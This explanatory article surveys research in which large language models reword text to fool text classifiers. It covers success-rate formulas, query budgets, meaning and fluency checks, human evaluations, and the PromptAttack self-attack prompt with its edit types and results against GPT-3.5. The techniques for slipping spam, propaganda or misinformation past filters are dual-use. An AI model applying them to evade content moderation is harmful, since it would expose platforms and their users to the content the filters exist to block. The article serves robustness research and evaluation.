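# Large language models that reword text to fool text classifiers

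## What the test is and how success is counted

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative, or hateful or harmless. Some classifiers are small neural networks trained for a single task on thousands of labelled examples. Others are general-purpose large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can sort texts without special training when a prompt lists the possible labels. Major online platforms use classifiers to filter users' posts. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) point out in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* that people whose posts are rejected have a reason to look for wording that gets through.

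Researchers reword text to fool classifiers so that they can learn how easily the classifiers break. They call the classifier under test the victim classifier. An adversarial example is an input that has been changed so that the victim now gets it wrong, even though its true label is the same as before. The idea comes from image recognition, where faint noise added to a photograph can change the classifier's label without changing anything a person would notice. In text, a reader can see every changed word, and one changed word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) therefore requires a successful example both to fool the model and to satisfy a set of linguistic constraints, which may cover its meaning, its grammar, its overlap with the original and whether a reader would suspect tampering. If a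 text meets only the first requirement, the classifier may just be responding to a real change in what the text says.

In one test by Przybyła and colleagues, a classifier trained to spot propaganda correctly flagged, with 94.76% certainty, a sentence that opened "Despite the hysteria of the left" and went on to call the Trump administration firm with Russia. The researchers then ran a word-substitution attack, a program that swaps single words for likely replacements until the label changes. It tried 26 variants before it replaced "Despite" with "Given", and the classifier switched to "no propaganda", with 54.65% certainty.

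Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used a large language model, here called the rewriter, to do the rewording. They take an input that the victim classifies correctly and prompt the rewriter for a new version, including an instruction to keep the meaning (the meaning instruction). They submit each version to the victim and ask for another until the label changes or the permitted number of tries runs out. The rewriter can fail to keep the meaning despite the instruction, so careful researchers also check the output's meaning with a formula, a second model or a human reader (the meaning check).

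### Who rewrites, and what the attacker learns

In a self-attack, the same model is both the rewriter and the victim. Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023) built one called PromptAttack in *An LLM Can Fool Itself*. It gives the model a text with its correct label and asks for a new text that the same model would mislabel. Rewriting and classifying use separate prompts. The tester needs access to only one model, and the method suits cases where the classifier is a language model. It cannot test most content filters. As Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) observe in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, an outsider cannot prompt a platform's filter to write anything. The filter also may not be a text-generating model at all.

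The alternative is to use a separate rewriter, in which case much depends on what the victim classifier returns after each attempt. A classifier normally estimates the probability that the text belongs to a class, then applies a threshold, typically 0.5, to assign a label. The attacker receives this probability under score feedback, but only the label under label-only feedback.

Suppose a filter gives an advertisement a spam score of 0.95 and a rewording lowers it to 0.60. Both scores are above the threshold, so with label-only feedback the attacker sees "spam" both times and learns only that the rewording failed. With score feedback, the attacker also learns that it nearly worked and can build the next version on it. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion used score feedback in their attack system, TREPAT, though they conceded that an ordinary user of a platform would typically see only the decision.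 They chose score feedback deliberately so that companies that run filters could use the tool but outside attackers could not use it directly. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) gave their rewriter only the target classifier's yes-or-no decision in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*.

In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3-70B each attack itself using label-only feedback. In another label-only test, GPT-4o reworded texts to fool Llama-3-70B.

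The other quantity to look for is the query budget, the number of times the attacker may query the victim classifier with versions of one input. *PivotAttack* (2026) defines the label-only problem as finding, for a classifier *f* and an input *X*, a text *X′* with the same meaning such that *f(X′)* ≠ *f(X)*, within a budget of *B* queries. Published values of *B* vary widely. Bethany and colleagues allowed ten queries, and Sultana and colleagues allowed up to eight rounds of feedback. The TREPAT experiments allowed 50 queries in their main comparison, because outside estimates suggest that social media sites accept between 10 and 100 posts a day from one user. Older word-substitution attacks sometimes sent several thousand queries to produce a single example, a volume at which a real platform would block the sender. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023), a study of defences, set no limit and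 noted that the field had no established protocol for choosing one.

If every rewording had an independent 10% chance of changing the label, one try would succeed on 10% of inputs, ten tries on 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and fifty on more than 99%. Real attempts are not independent, because some texts are easier to flip than others. Sultana and colleagues found that different attack methods succeeded on largely overlapping sets of texts. The success rate therefore grows more slowly with extra tries than this calculation suggests, but it still grows enough that a success rate is hard to interpret without its query budget.

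### The attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate: of the inputs that the victim first classified correctly, the share that it gets wrong after rewriting. Xu and colleagues write it in a form equivalent to this:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\sum_{(x,y)} \mathbb{1}[f(x)=y]\cdot \mathbb{1}[f(x')\neq y]}{\sum_{(x,y)} \mathbb{1}[f(x)=y]}$$

Here *x* is an original text, *y* its true label, *x′* the rewritten text and *f* the victim classifier. The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is not, so both sums count texts.

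The denominator excludes texts that the victim misclassified before the attack, because counting them as successes would credit the attack with the victim's own mistakes. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) gives the same reason in statistical terms, that the restriction keeps the model's accuracy on unaltered texts from confounding the result. For example, if one victim classifies 180 of 200 texts correctly and another 120, and an attack flips 60 correct classifications for each, dividing by 200 gives a success rate of 30% for both. Dividing by the number of texts each victim classified correctly gives 33% for the first and 50% for the second.

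The numerator is harder because someone has to decide which flips count. In an invented example, the victim classifies 180 of 200 texts correctly, and rewriting changes the label of 90 of those 180. An automatic meaning check passes 54 of the 90, and human readers agree that 40 of the 54 kept their meaning. The numerator could be 90, 54 or 40.

| What counts as a success | Successes | Share of the 180 first classified correctly | Share of all 200 |
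|---|---|---|---|
| The label changed | 90 | 50% | 45% |
| The label changed and the automatic check passed the text | 54 | 30% | 27% |
| The label changed, the check passed the text and human readers agreed | 40 | 22.2% | 20% |

All three figures in the third column are attack success rates as the literature uses the term, and all come from one experiment. Even the 22.2% figure depends on the assumption that the automatic check was right to reject the other 36 texts, which no human read. If six of them had kept their meaning, the rate would be 46 out of 180, or 25.6%.

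Published success rates fall by similar amounts when the checks are stricter. Xu and colleagues reported an average success rate of 59.90% for one version of their attack on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 without the automatic filter and 42.54% with it. Morris and colleagues kept the search procedure of an existing word-substitution attack but tightened its limits on meaning and grammar, setting the meaning thresholds by what human judges accepted. The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports an estimated "real" success rate after human annotators have scored how similar the sentences are.

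The share of flips that survive human reading varies widely between studies. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, applied 14 attack methods and found that at least four of five annotators agreed on the original label for only about 10% of the generated examples. This strict standard rejects ambiguous texts as well as altered ones. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), an entry in a competition on misinformation classifiers, reports a manual score of 0.11 for its own examples. In a small human test in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024), the true label survived in 59% of cases for one attack and 50% for another. The paper warns that the measurement has no standard settings and that the result depends on the instructions to the raters, their leniency and the choice of dataset. These results come mostly from attacks that predate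 language-model rewriters or do not use them, so they do not predict how a modern rewriter will perform. They do show that it is not unusual for human reading to reduce a count of 90 flips to 40.

The success rate also depends on how a study treats rejected rewrites. In the formula of Xu and colleagues, a rewrite that fails the filter is replaced by the original text, which the victim classifies correctly, so the attempt counts as a failure and the denominator stays at 180. A study could instead discard the 36 rejected cases, and the rate would then be 54 out of 144, or 37.5%, rather than the 30% in the table. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) discarded the poorest human rewrites when they compared people and a language model as rewriters in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*.

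Papers also use the name "attack success rate" for different formulas. *TextDecepter* (2020) defines it as the victim's accuracy before the attack minus its accuracy afterwards. *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2024) divides the number of adversarial examples by the number of texts sampled. With the invented numbers, both definitions give 45%, while the standard one gives 50%, and the gap widens as the victim's initial accuracy falls.

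Some researchers narrow the set of inputs further. Pfründer and colleagues attacked only statements that their classifier had labelled correctly with a confidence of at least 0.8, which left 262 of the 505 in the test set. They reasoned that a drop in confidence from 55% to 45% flips the label, while a much larger drop from 90% to 60% does not. Leaving out borderline cases makes attempts more comparable, and it probably lowers the success rate below what the same rewriter would achieve on every correctly classified text. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion also narrow the set by the direction of the attack. Their targeted attacks use only non-credible texts that the classifier had caught, since those are the ones a malicious author wants to get past the filter. Their untargeted setting counts any change of verdict as a success, including one that corrects the classifier's error.

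### Keeping the meaning and keeping the label

An adversarial example must keep its true label, but researchers usually instruct the rewriter to keep the meaning, and most checks test for meaning as well. Preserved meaning is often a safe stand-in for a preserved label, but Morris and colleagues give an exception. If a classifier sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves a passage's meaning but changes its correct label.

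For sentiment the label follows from the meaning. A film review that calls the plot dull is negative, and a faithful rewording of it is negative too. The same holds for the benchmark tasks on which many of these experiments rely, which come from GLUE, a standard collection of English-language tests:

- Film-review sentiment (SST-2) asks whether a sentence from a review is positive or negative.
- Duplicate questions (QQP) asks whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing.
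- Textual entailment asks whether one text follows from another. RTE and MNLI pose this question directly, and QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

In each of these tasks, the label depends only on what the texts say, so texts with the same meaning have the same label. Texts with the same label can still differ in meaning. For example, "I loved the food" and "I loved the music" share a sentiment but mean different things. *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (2022) therefore had raters judge meaning and sentiment separately. When a rewrite changes both, the victim classifier's new answer is correct. Morris and colleagues found an attack that had changed a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one and its "romantic ride" to a "sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its label from positive to negative, as any reader would.

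Success is harder to judge for hate speech and propaganda, because the label depends partly on wording. In the propaganda task of Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, a sentence counts as propaganda if it contains any of 14 rhetorical techniques marked by professional annotators. The task description mentions appeals to emotion and common fallacies. In the earlier sentence about "the hysteria of the left", changing "Despite" to "Given" shifts the meaning slightly but leaves the loaded word in place, so the old label still fits. Changing "hysteria" to "objections" would keep the claim roughly the same but remove the appeal to emotion, so "no propaganda" might well be the right answer. A study that checked only the meaning would then record a success for the attack even though the classifier had made no error.

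Language models are prone to this kind of change. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion noticed that their rewriters often replaced sensitive, toxic or crude phrasing with euphemisms, most of which the system's own filter then removed. The attack success rate is supposed to count the classifier's errors, and whether accepting a politer version of a hateful message is an error depends on the label of the new version, which someone has to assign. The cleanest remedy is to show raters the rewritten text and ask them to classify it, as *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked texts, did with five workers for each text it evaluated. Even so, it is fair to object that the classifier has failed at its purpose if a hostile message reaches its audience in politer words, since a malicious author does not care about the annotators' definition.

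Rewording a text does not change its label if the label depends on whether the text is true or where it came from. In the benchmark of Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, the labels of hyperpartisan news articles follow the political bias of the outlet that published them, so rewriting an article in sober prose does not change its label, although the classifier can judge only by style. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar attack on detectors of machine-written text. There too the label stays the same, since a machine's paraphrase of a machine's text is still machine-written.

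With such labels, any faithful rewording that changes the classifier's verdict causes an error by definition. But raters can't verify the label by reading the text, because people detect lies at barely better than chance. Pfründer and colleagues instead gave raters a three-sentence summary of the original story and asked whether the rewritten statement followed from it realistically. For a true story, the answer also helps check the label, because a rewriter that adds an invented detail makes part of the account false.

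## How sameness of meaning and fluency are measured

### The set of permitted rewordings

Every study of this kind has a set of permitted rewordings, and its meaning check defines that set. If the check produces a similarity score and the researchers accept any score at or above a threshold τ, the permitted rewordings of a text *x* are

$$S(x) = \{\,x' : \text{check}(x, x') \geq \tau\,\}$$

For a check that measures difference, such as the share of words changed, the threshold is a maximum and the inequality turns round.

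An attack succeeds on *x* when the attacker finds a member of *S(x)* that the victim misclassifies, so its success rate depends on the check that defines *S(x)*. Raising τ under the same formula can only shrink *S(x)*. Changing the formula removes some rewordings and adds others, so two success rates of 60% under different checks may come from different texts. Xu and colleagues use two sets in one study. They limit both the share of changed words and the loss of similarity when their model edits single letters or words, but only the loss of similarity when it rewrites a whole sentence.

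Failing to find an adversarial example does not show that *S(x)* contains none. A twelve-word sentence in which each word has five acceptable substitutes has 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, versions even with the word order fixed, and an attacker limited to fifty queries can try only fifty of them. The success rate counts only the texts for which the search found a misclassified version, so it is a lower bound on the share of texts that have one in *S(x)*. A better rewriter can raise the rate without any change in the victim.

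The interpretation of a study's results depends on whether its check accepts the right rewordings. A loose check accepts some that change the true label, while a strict one can reject faithful paraphrases, so that the study ignores much of what a language model does when asked to reword a text.

### Counting changed words and characters

The simplest check is the word modification ratio:

$$h_{\text{word}}(x, x') = \frac{\text{number of words changed}}{\text{number of words in } x}$$

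Xu and colleagues cap the share of changed words at 15% for small edits, which allows only one change in a twelve-word text. One change can be enough to reverse the meaning. In the invented review "I would recommend this film to anyone who enjoys a good thriller," inserting "never" after "would" counts as a change of about 8%, so the edit passes. "You should see this film if you like watching an exciting thriller" gives the same advice as the original, but it fails because nine of its twelve words, or 75%, are different.

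The cap on changed words makes sense for attacks that plant typos or swap synonyms, where each extra edit is another chance to drift from the original. It suits language-model rewriters badly. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (Kassem and Saad, 2024) applied almost the opposite rule when assembling sentence pairs to train a paraphrasing model, discarding pairs that shared more than half their words. That filter would keep the faithful thriller paraphrase and reject the "never" version.

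Character similarity works at a finer grain. BODEGA, the benchmark that Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion built for credibility classifiers, uses the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* gives the formula:

$$\text{char}(x, x') = 1 - \frac{\text{lev}(x, x')}{\max(|x|, |x'|)}$$

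The bars stand for length in characters. The invented review has 64 characters without its full stop, and "never" adds five letters and a space, so the score is 1 − 6/70, or 0.91. A high score means that the new text looks like the old one, which matters if the attacker wants nobody to notice the edit, but it does not measure whether the meaning is the same.

### Comparing embeddings

Most current checks use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network computes for a word or text. Words that people use in similar ways get similar vectors. Cosine similarity compares two vectors by the angle between them and equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

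The direct application is sentence-embedding similarity. As *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) describes it, a model such as Sentence-BERT splits each sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a vector for every token and pools them into one vector *B* for the whole sentence. The check is then

$$\text{sim}(x, x') = \frac{B(x) \cdot B(x')}{\lVert B(x) \rVert \, \lVert B(x') \rVert}$$

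Embedding similarity rewards shared subject matter whether or not the words are the same, so a faithful paraphrase does much better than it would under a limit on the number of changed words. Its weakness is that pooling reduces the whole text to one vector, and a single negation or changed name may shift that vector only slightly, especially in a long passage.

BERTScore skips the pooling and matches the texts word by word. For each word in the rewording it finds the most similar word in the original and averages these best matches, which gives the precision *P*. It then does the same from the original's side, which gives the recall *R*. The final score is their harmonic mean, an average that leans towards the lower of the two:

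$$P = \frac{1}{|x'|}\sum_{j} \max_{i}\, v_i^{\top} v'_j \qquad R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i} \max_{j}\, v_i^{\top} v'_j \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here *v* and *v′* are the word vectors of the original and the rewording, scaled so that each product is a cosine similarity, and |*x*| and |*x′*| now count words. If precision is 0.96 and recall is 0.92, the score is (2 × 0.96 × 0.92) / (0.96 + 0.92), or about 0.94. That is about equal to the highest cut-off used by Xu and colleagues, whose cut-offs range from 0.92 to 0.94 depending on the task. The lower recall suggests that something in the original, perhaps a qualification, has no close counterpart in the rewording, but the combined score doesn't show whether precision or recall is lower.

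The vectors depend on context, so "bank" in a sentence about rivers has a different vector from "bank" in a sentence about loans. This helps with matching synonyms but does little to detect negation. In a made-up example, suppose the twelve shared words in the "never" review match their counterparts at 0.98 and the best match for "never" is 0.60. Recall is 0.98, precision is (12 × 0.98 + 0.60) / 13, or 0.95, and the score is 0.97. Suppose also that the three shared words in the faithful paraphrase match at 0.95 and the nine new ones at 0.85. Precision, recall and the score are then all about 0.88. Any threshold between 0.88 and 0.97 would accept the reversed review and reject the faithful paraphrase.

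Kassem and Saad give a real example of the same weakness, in which BERTScore rates "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop" as highly similar. The two nouns have similar vectors because they occur in similar contexts, and the other words match almost perfectly. The swap is harmless when a classifier judges sentiment, but it changes the correct answer when a classifier compares claims with evidence.

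BLEURT replaces the fixed formula with a trained one. It is a neural network that takes both texts and returns a single number,

$$\text{BLEURT}(x, x') = f_{\theta}(x, x')$$

where θ stands for the weights that its developers adjusted until the output correlated with human judgements of quality. In principle it can learn that a negation matters more than a synonym. In practice its scores reflect the kinds of text and error in its training data, and adversarial edits may look like neither.

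BODEGA uses BLEURT as its semantic score and multiplies it by the character score and by 1 if the victim classifier changed its decision or 0 if it did not. In the competition that the OpenFact team entered, the scoring system split long texts into sentences and averaged the sentence scores. The team's examples averaged six sentences. If five sentences are unchanged and score 1.0, while the sixth now asserts the opposite and scores 0.3, the average is 0.88, even though a fact-checker's verdict may depend on the sixth sentence.

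### Entailment and ratings by a language model

Mutual entailment asks a logical question in place of a geometric one: does each text follow from the other? Kassem and Saad compute it as

$$\text{MI}(A, B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,L(A \Rightarrow B) + L(B \Rightarrow A)\,\right]$$

where *L* is the probability of entailment according to a classifier trained on sentence pairs that people had labelled as entailing, contradicting or neither. They argue that it captures inferences which embedding scores miss. On the two reviews it should do what the word cap could not, since the "never" version contradicts the original and the paraphrase roughly follows from it in both directions.

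Averaging the entailment probabilities in both directions can miss omissions. For example, if "The room was loud and the food was excellent" becomes "The food was excellent", the first might entail the second with a probability of 0.98, and the second might entail the first with a probability of only 0.04. The mean is 0.51, which clears the 50% cut-off that Kassem and Saad set for keeping an example. Taking the smaller of the two probabilities would catch the omission. The check also depends on an entailment classifier, and Xu and colleagues fooled much larger models on entailment. A rewriter that searches for wording that confuses the victim classifier may therefore confuse the check too. Strict entailment can also reject a paraphrase that any reader would accept, such as one that replaces "good" with "exciting", because "exciting" does not strictly follow from "good".

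Since 2023 some researchers have asked a large language model to rate the similarity of two texts, for example from 1 to 10. Sultana and colleagues used such ratings in their attack, and the rewriter tried again when the rating was too low. They had to tune the threshold separately for each judge model. Llama-3-70B gave 1 or 2 to dissimilar pairs and 6 or more to similar ones, and never used 3, 4 or 5, so any threshold from 3 to 6 would have accepted the same pairs. GPT-4o's ratings were spread more evenly, and the researchers chose a threshold of 7 because the examples looked better to them at that level.

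A language model's rating can in principle reflect a negation, an omission and a change of tone together, which none of the formulas above can do. But there is no equation to inspect, and the rating can change with the wording of the request or the model version. These models also make errors, such as giving high ratings to rewordings that had lost most of the original.

### How well the checks agree with people

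In InCrediblAE, a task at the 2024 CheckThat! competition, six teams altered texts to fool credibility classifiers in five subject areas. The organisers ranked the teams by BODEGA score, which uses BLEURT, and then had people judge a sample of the altered texts. Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe this human evaluation in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*. The sample contained 100 successful examples from each team, all from the fact-checking area and all aimed at the same classifier, which had been trained on earlier adversarial examples to make it more robust. One participant and one organiser judged each of the 600 pairs, with the changes highlighted, as "preserves the meaning", "changes the meaning" or "no sense". A third person settled disagreements.

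The table compares the automatic scores for that area and classifier with the human judgments. Its last column multiplies the share of texts whose label changed by the share that kept their meaning, to estimate the share of all attacked texts that did both.

| Team and main technique | Labels changed | Mean BLEURT | BODEGA | Meaning kept, according to people | Label changed and meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
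| SINAI (look-alike characters) | 50% | 0.89 | 0.44 | 99% | 50% |
| MMU_NLP (look-alike characters, word swaps) | 68% | 0.78 | 0.51 | 96% | 65% |
| TurQUaz (look-alike characters, split words) | 100% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri (word swaps) | 100% | 0.68 | 0.66 | 14% | 14% |
| OpenFact (word swaps) | 100% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners (word swaps and deletions) | 100% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 7% | 7% |

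Across the six teams, the rank correlation between mean BLEURT and the human verdicts is 0.09, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. TextTrojaners ranked second for meaning by BLEURT but last by human judgment. The correlation between BODEGA and the human verdicts is −0.94, which is almost exactly the reverse order. Six teams are too few for a precise estimate, and part of the reversal arises because BODEGA also gives higher scores for a high share of changed labels, while the judges saw only rewordings that had changed the label. But the gap between an average BLEURT of 0.82 and a human figure of 11% does not depend on the ranking.

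These pairs also test the measures on texts that overlap heavily but differ in meaning. Every team's average character similarity was at least 0.94, yet the three teams that relied on swapping words kept the meaning in at most 14% of cases. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* sorted some of the OpenFact team's failures. About half introduced false information, such as changing a "professional athlete" to a "professional maid". About a quarter negated the original, so that a film that "did not have a soundtrack" "did include" one. The team attributed the gap between similarity scores and preserved meaning to BLEURT's low sensitivity and its averaging over sentences. It added that most sentences in a multi-sentence example did keep their meaning, but this is of little help in a task where the label depends on one claim.

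Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. The first two judges agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Given how often each category occurred, this means they gave the same verdict on roughly 70% of the pairs. SINAI's 99% doesn't show how well any check would handle a paraphrase, because the team replaced letters with look-alikes, such as the figure 1 for the letter l, which leaves the words intact for a reader. Przybyła, Wu and colleagues note that readers might distrust a text with oddly shaped letters, which the evaluation did not measure.

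CheckThat! Lab's *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset* contains the texts and the verdicts, so other researchers can run their own checks against them. Its summary lists 318 pairs that kept the meaning, 246 that changed it and 116 that made no sense. That is 680 pairs, compared with 600 in the competition paper, but the share that kept the meaning is nearly the same, at 47% and 48% respectively.

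Two features of the study limit how well its results apply to other subjects and other kinds of rewriting. The organisers chose fact-checking because they considered it the hardest area for automatic evaluation, since a changed year or name can turn a true claim false. The submissions in the table swapped words or characters. TurQUaz also tried Llama 3 and Mistral as rewriters, but its genetic algorithm, a search that combines and mutates character edits, did better. A modern language model that rewrites whole sentences probably makes different mistakes from a program that fills a gap with any word that fits, so a check that misses "maid" in place of "athlete" might do better or worse on the language model's mistakes.

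Research outside adversarial testing also suggests caution about automatic measures of meaning. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), which concerns legal texts, describes a 2023 study by Beauchemin and colleagues that compared 22 automatic measures with human ratings of whether simplified sentences kept their meaning. Many of the older measures correlated poorly with the ratings, and most of those built on transformers, the type of network behind BERTScore and BLEURT, correlated weakly. Many measures also failed a sanity test that required them to give the highest score to two identical sentences and the lowest to two unrelated ones. The researchers then trained their own measure, MeaningBERT, specifically on meaning preservation. It passed the sanity test and agreed better with the human ratings.

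Papers that use BERTScore often describe it more favorably. *COMPASS* (2026) calls it substantially closer to human judgement than BLEU or ROUGE, two older measures that count shared word sequences. That can be true even if BERTScore agrees only weakly with human judgement, because BLEU and ROUGE agree with it poorly. In the work that Beauchemin's study extends, BLEU showed little or no correlation with meaning preservation when the rewriter split sentences. Outperforming BLEU also doesn't make BERTScore accurate enough for calculating an attack success rate. For that, the researcher needs to know how many of the rewordings above the threshold people would reject and how many below it they would accept, which can't be read from a correlation.

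### Fluency

An adversarial example can keep its meaning and still look tampered with. One edit that Xu and colleagues requested adds a random social media handle to the end of a review, which doesn't change the opinion but would seem odd to most readers. Studies therefore also measure fluency, or how much a text reads like ordinary writing.

The standard automatic measure is perplexity. A language model reads the text from left to right and assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and perplexity summarises how improbable the sequence was:

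$$\text{PPL}(w_1 \dots w_N) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})\right)$$

If every word in a text had a probability of 1/20, its perplexity would be 20. Lower values mean more predictable text. Misspellings and words that clash with their context raise perplexity, so it catches clumsy word substitutions well. Because perplexity is an average, one strange phrase may barely change the score of a long passage. Windowed perplexity addresses this by scoring short stretches separately.

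Perplexity is computed from the reworded text alone, so it cannot detect a change of meaning. "I would never recommend this film" is about as ordinary a sentence as its opposite. Perplexity also favours language-model rewriters, since they choose words to which language models assign high probability. A rewording with lower perplexity than its human original may just be blander. Values from different studies are comparable only if they were computed with the same scoring model.

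Sultana and colleagues used perplexity as a defence, expecting adversarial texts to look unnatural. They set the detector so that it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary texts. It missed 91% to 100% of the examples from their main attack, depending on the model and dataset, and the windowed version missed at least 98%. They also tested an attack that plants explicit instructions to the classifier in the text. Windowed perplexity missed only 7% of those examples on one spam dataset, but nearly all of them on several others. The researchers concluded that their rewordings scored like clean text. That is good evidence of fluency in the narrow sense of predictable wording, but it doesn't show whether the spam still advertised the same thing.

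A second measure uses a grammar checker to count the errors in the original and the reworded text, and researchers report the difference. This separates errors the attack introduced from those already there, which matters for tweets and reviews. The measure misses sentences that are grammatical but strange, such as one in which the rewording has turned an athlete into a maid. A rewording that corrects slang and missing capitals can even score better than the original, though those corrections may be what changed the classifier's label.

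The remaining method is to ask people. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion evaluated TREPAT manually, citing the poor match between automatic scores and human judgement at InCrediblAE. Two linguists judged a 20% sample of the cases in which both TREPAT and the best competing attack had succeeded. For each case, they saw the original and the two altered versions in random order, with the changes marked, and chose the version that kept the meaning better and the one that read more naturally. The instructions described natural language as fluent, grammatical and authentic, as opposed to artificial and manipulated. The linguists could answer "both" or "neither" but were encouraged to decide even on small differences. Both linguists judged a quarter of the cases so that the researchers could measure agreement.

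Asking about meaning and naturalness separately avoids a problem with the InCrediblAE categories, where "no sense" mixes the two. Comparing a pair of texts is also easier for raters than placing a sentence on an abstract scale. But it only ranks one attack against another, so a rewording that changed the meaning can still win if the other changed it more. To find out how many rewordings kept the meaning, or would pass as ordinary writing, raters have to judge each one on its own, preferably with unaltered texts mixed in to show how often they call genuine writing unnatural.

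## Benchmark experiments in which a model attacks itself

In PromptAttack, one language model rewrites a text and then, under a separate prompt, classifies its own rewording. Xu and colleagues released the method in October 2023 and published it in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They tested it on the GLUE tasks with the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2. All three models are long out of date, so the success rates don't indicate how current systems would do. The design is still worth studying because it raises questions that apply to any study reporting that a model fooled itself.

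### The prompt

The attack prompt has three parts. The *original input* contains the text and its correct label. The *attack objective* requires a new text that keeps the original meaning but "should be classified" under a different label. The *attack guidance* specifies one kind of edit and instructs the model to return only the new text.

Xu and colleagues illustrate their attack with a film review complaining that "the only excitement comes when the credits finally roll" and the audience can leave. They label the review negative in the original input, ask in the objective for a version with the same meaning that should be classified as positive, and allow up to two extra characters at the end in the guidance. GPT-3.5 returned the review with a smiley, ":)", after the last word. The researchers then asked GPT-3.5, in a fresh prompt without the label, whether the tone was positive or negative.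 It answered "positive", though it had answered "negative" for the original. A human reader would still see a complaint, so this is a convincing adversarial example.

The researchers do not tell the model that the new label should be wrong, or that the same model will do the classifying. Taken literally, the two conditions contradict each other, since a review with the same meaning has the same sentiment. The model can meet both only if some classifier makes a mistake. If it finds no such mistake, the easiest way to meet the second condition is to break the first by writing a more positive review. The check on the output therefore matters more here than after a plain request for a paraphrase.

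Some GLUE tasks use pairs of texts, and the attack changes only one text in each pair. For duplicate questions, the model rewrites the first question. For MNLI, it rewrites the premise, which is the text that the other may or may not follow from. MNLI has three labels (entailment, contradiction and neutral), and the attack succeeds if it produces either wrong label.

### Nine kinds of edit

Xu and colleagues wrote nine versions of the guidance, three for characters, three for words and three for whole sentences. In one variant, they add five examples to the guidance, each pairing a sentence with an edited version of it. The table gives the attack success rate against GPT-3.5 for each version used alone. The averages cover six test sets, two of them from MNLI.

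| Edit the model must make | Film-review sentiment, no examples | Film-review sentiment, five examples | Average, no examples | Average, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put typos in up to two words | 4.31% | 3.13% | 10.09% | 10.05% |
| Change up to two letters | 17.76% | 18.87% | 14.60% | 16.58% |
| Add up to two characters at the end | 3.87% | 5.51% | 8.85% | 10.37% |
| Replace up to two words with synonyms | 1.38% | 6.44% | 3.23% | 6.76% |
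| Delete up to two unimportant words | 4.88% | 6.20% | 5.31% | 8.41% |
| Add up to two neutral words | 21.69% | 33.66% | 9.67% | 13.36% |
| Add a random social media handle | 22.36% | 25.75% | 13.70% | 15.23% |
| Paraphrase the sentence | 10.41% | 39.18% | 9.57% | 14.96% |
| Change the syntax of the sentence | 17.55% | 48.87% | 11.75% | 16.99% |

Paraphrasing and changing the syntax are the only instructions that call for a reworded sentence. Without examples they succeed on 9.57% and 11.75% of texts on average, less often than changing two letters (14.60%) or adding a meaningless handle (13.70%). Xu and colleagues conclude that sentence-level edits are the strongest kind, but without examples the three sentence-level instructions average 11.7% and the three character-level ones 11.2%. The sentence-level average is also raised by the handle, which rewords nothing. The meaning check probably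 lowers the paraphrase rates, because a faithful paraphrase with new vocabulary can fail it.

The five examples help rewording a great deal only on film reviews, the sentiment test set, where the paraphrase rate rises from 10.41% to 39.18% and the syntax rate from 17.55% to 48.87%. On the other five test sets, the average paraphrase rate goes from 9.4% to 10.1%, and the average syntax rate stays at 10.6%.

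The published examples suggest one reason for the difference. A reviewer had joked that the film-maker Green should hang on to a ski mask, since robbery might be the only way to fund his next project. GPT-3.5 paraphrased this as advice to keep the mask because "it may provide the necessary means to finance his next project", which removes the robbery and most of the insult. Under the syntax instruction, GPT-3.5 took a review that called the film *Chelsea Walls* "a triple-espresso endurance challenge" and made the challenge "exhilarating". It then classified both new sentences as positive. The second classification is arguably not an error, because the rewrite had added a word of praise. One adjective can easily shift sentiment, whereas reversing an entailment label requires changing the facts.

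### The filter

Every rewording must pass the BERTScore check described earlier, and character and word edits must also stay under the 15% cap on changed words. The instructions allow two changed words, but a text needs at least fourteen words to pass with two changes, and a text of six words or fewer can't pass with even one.

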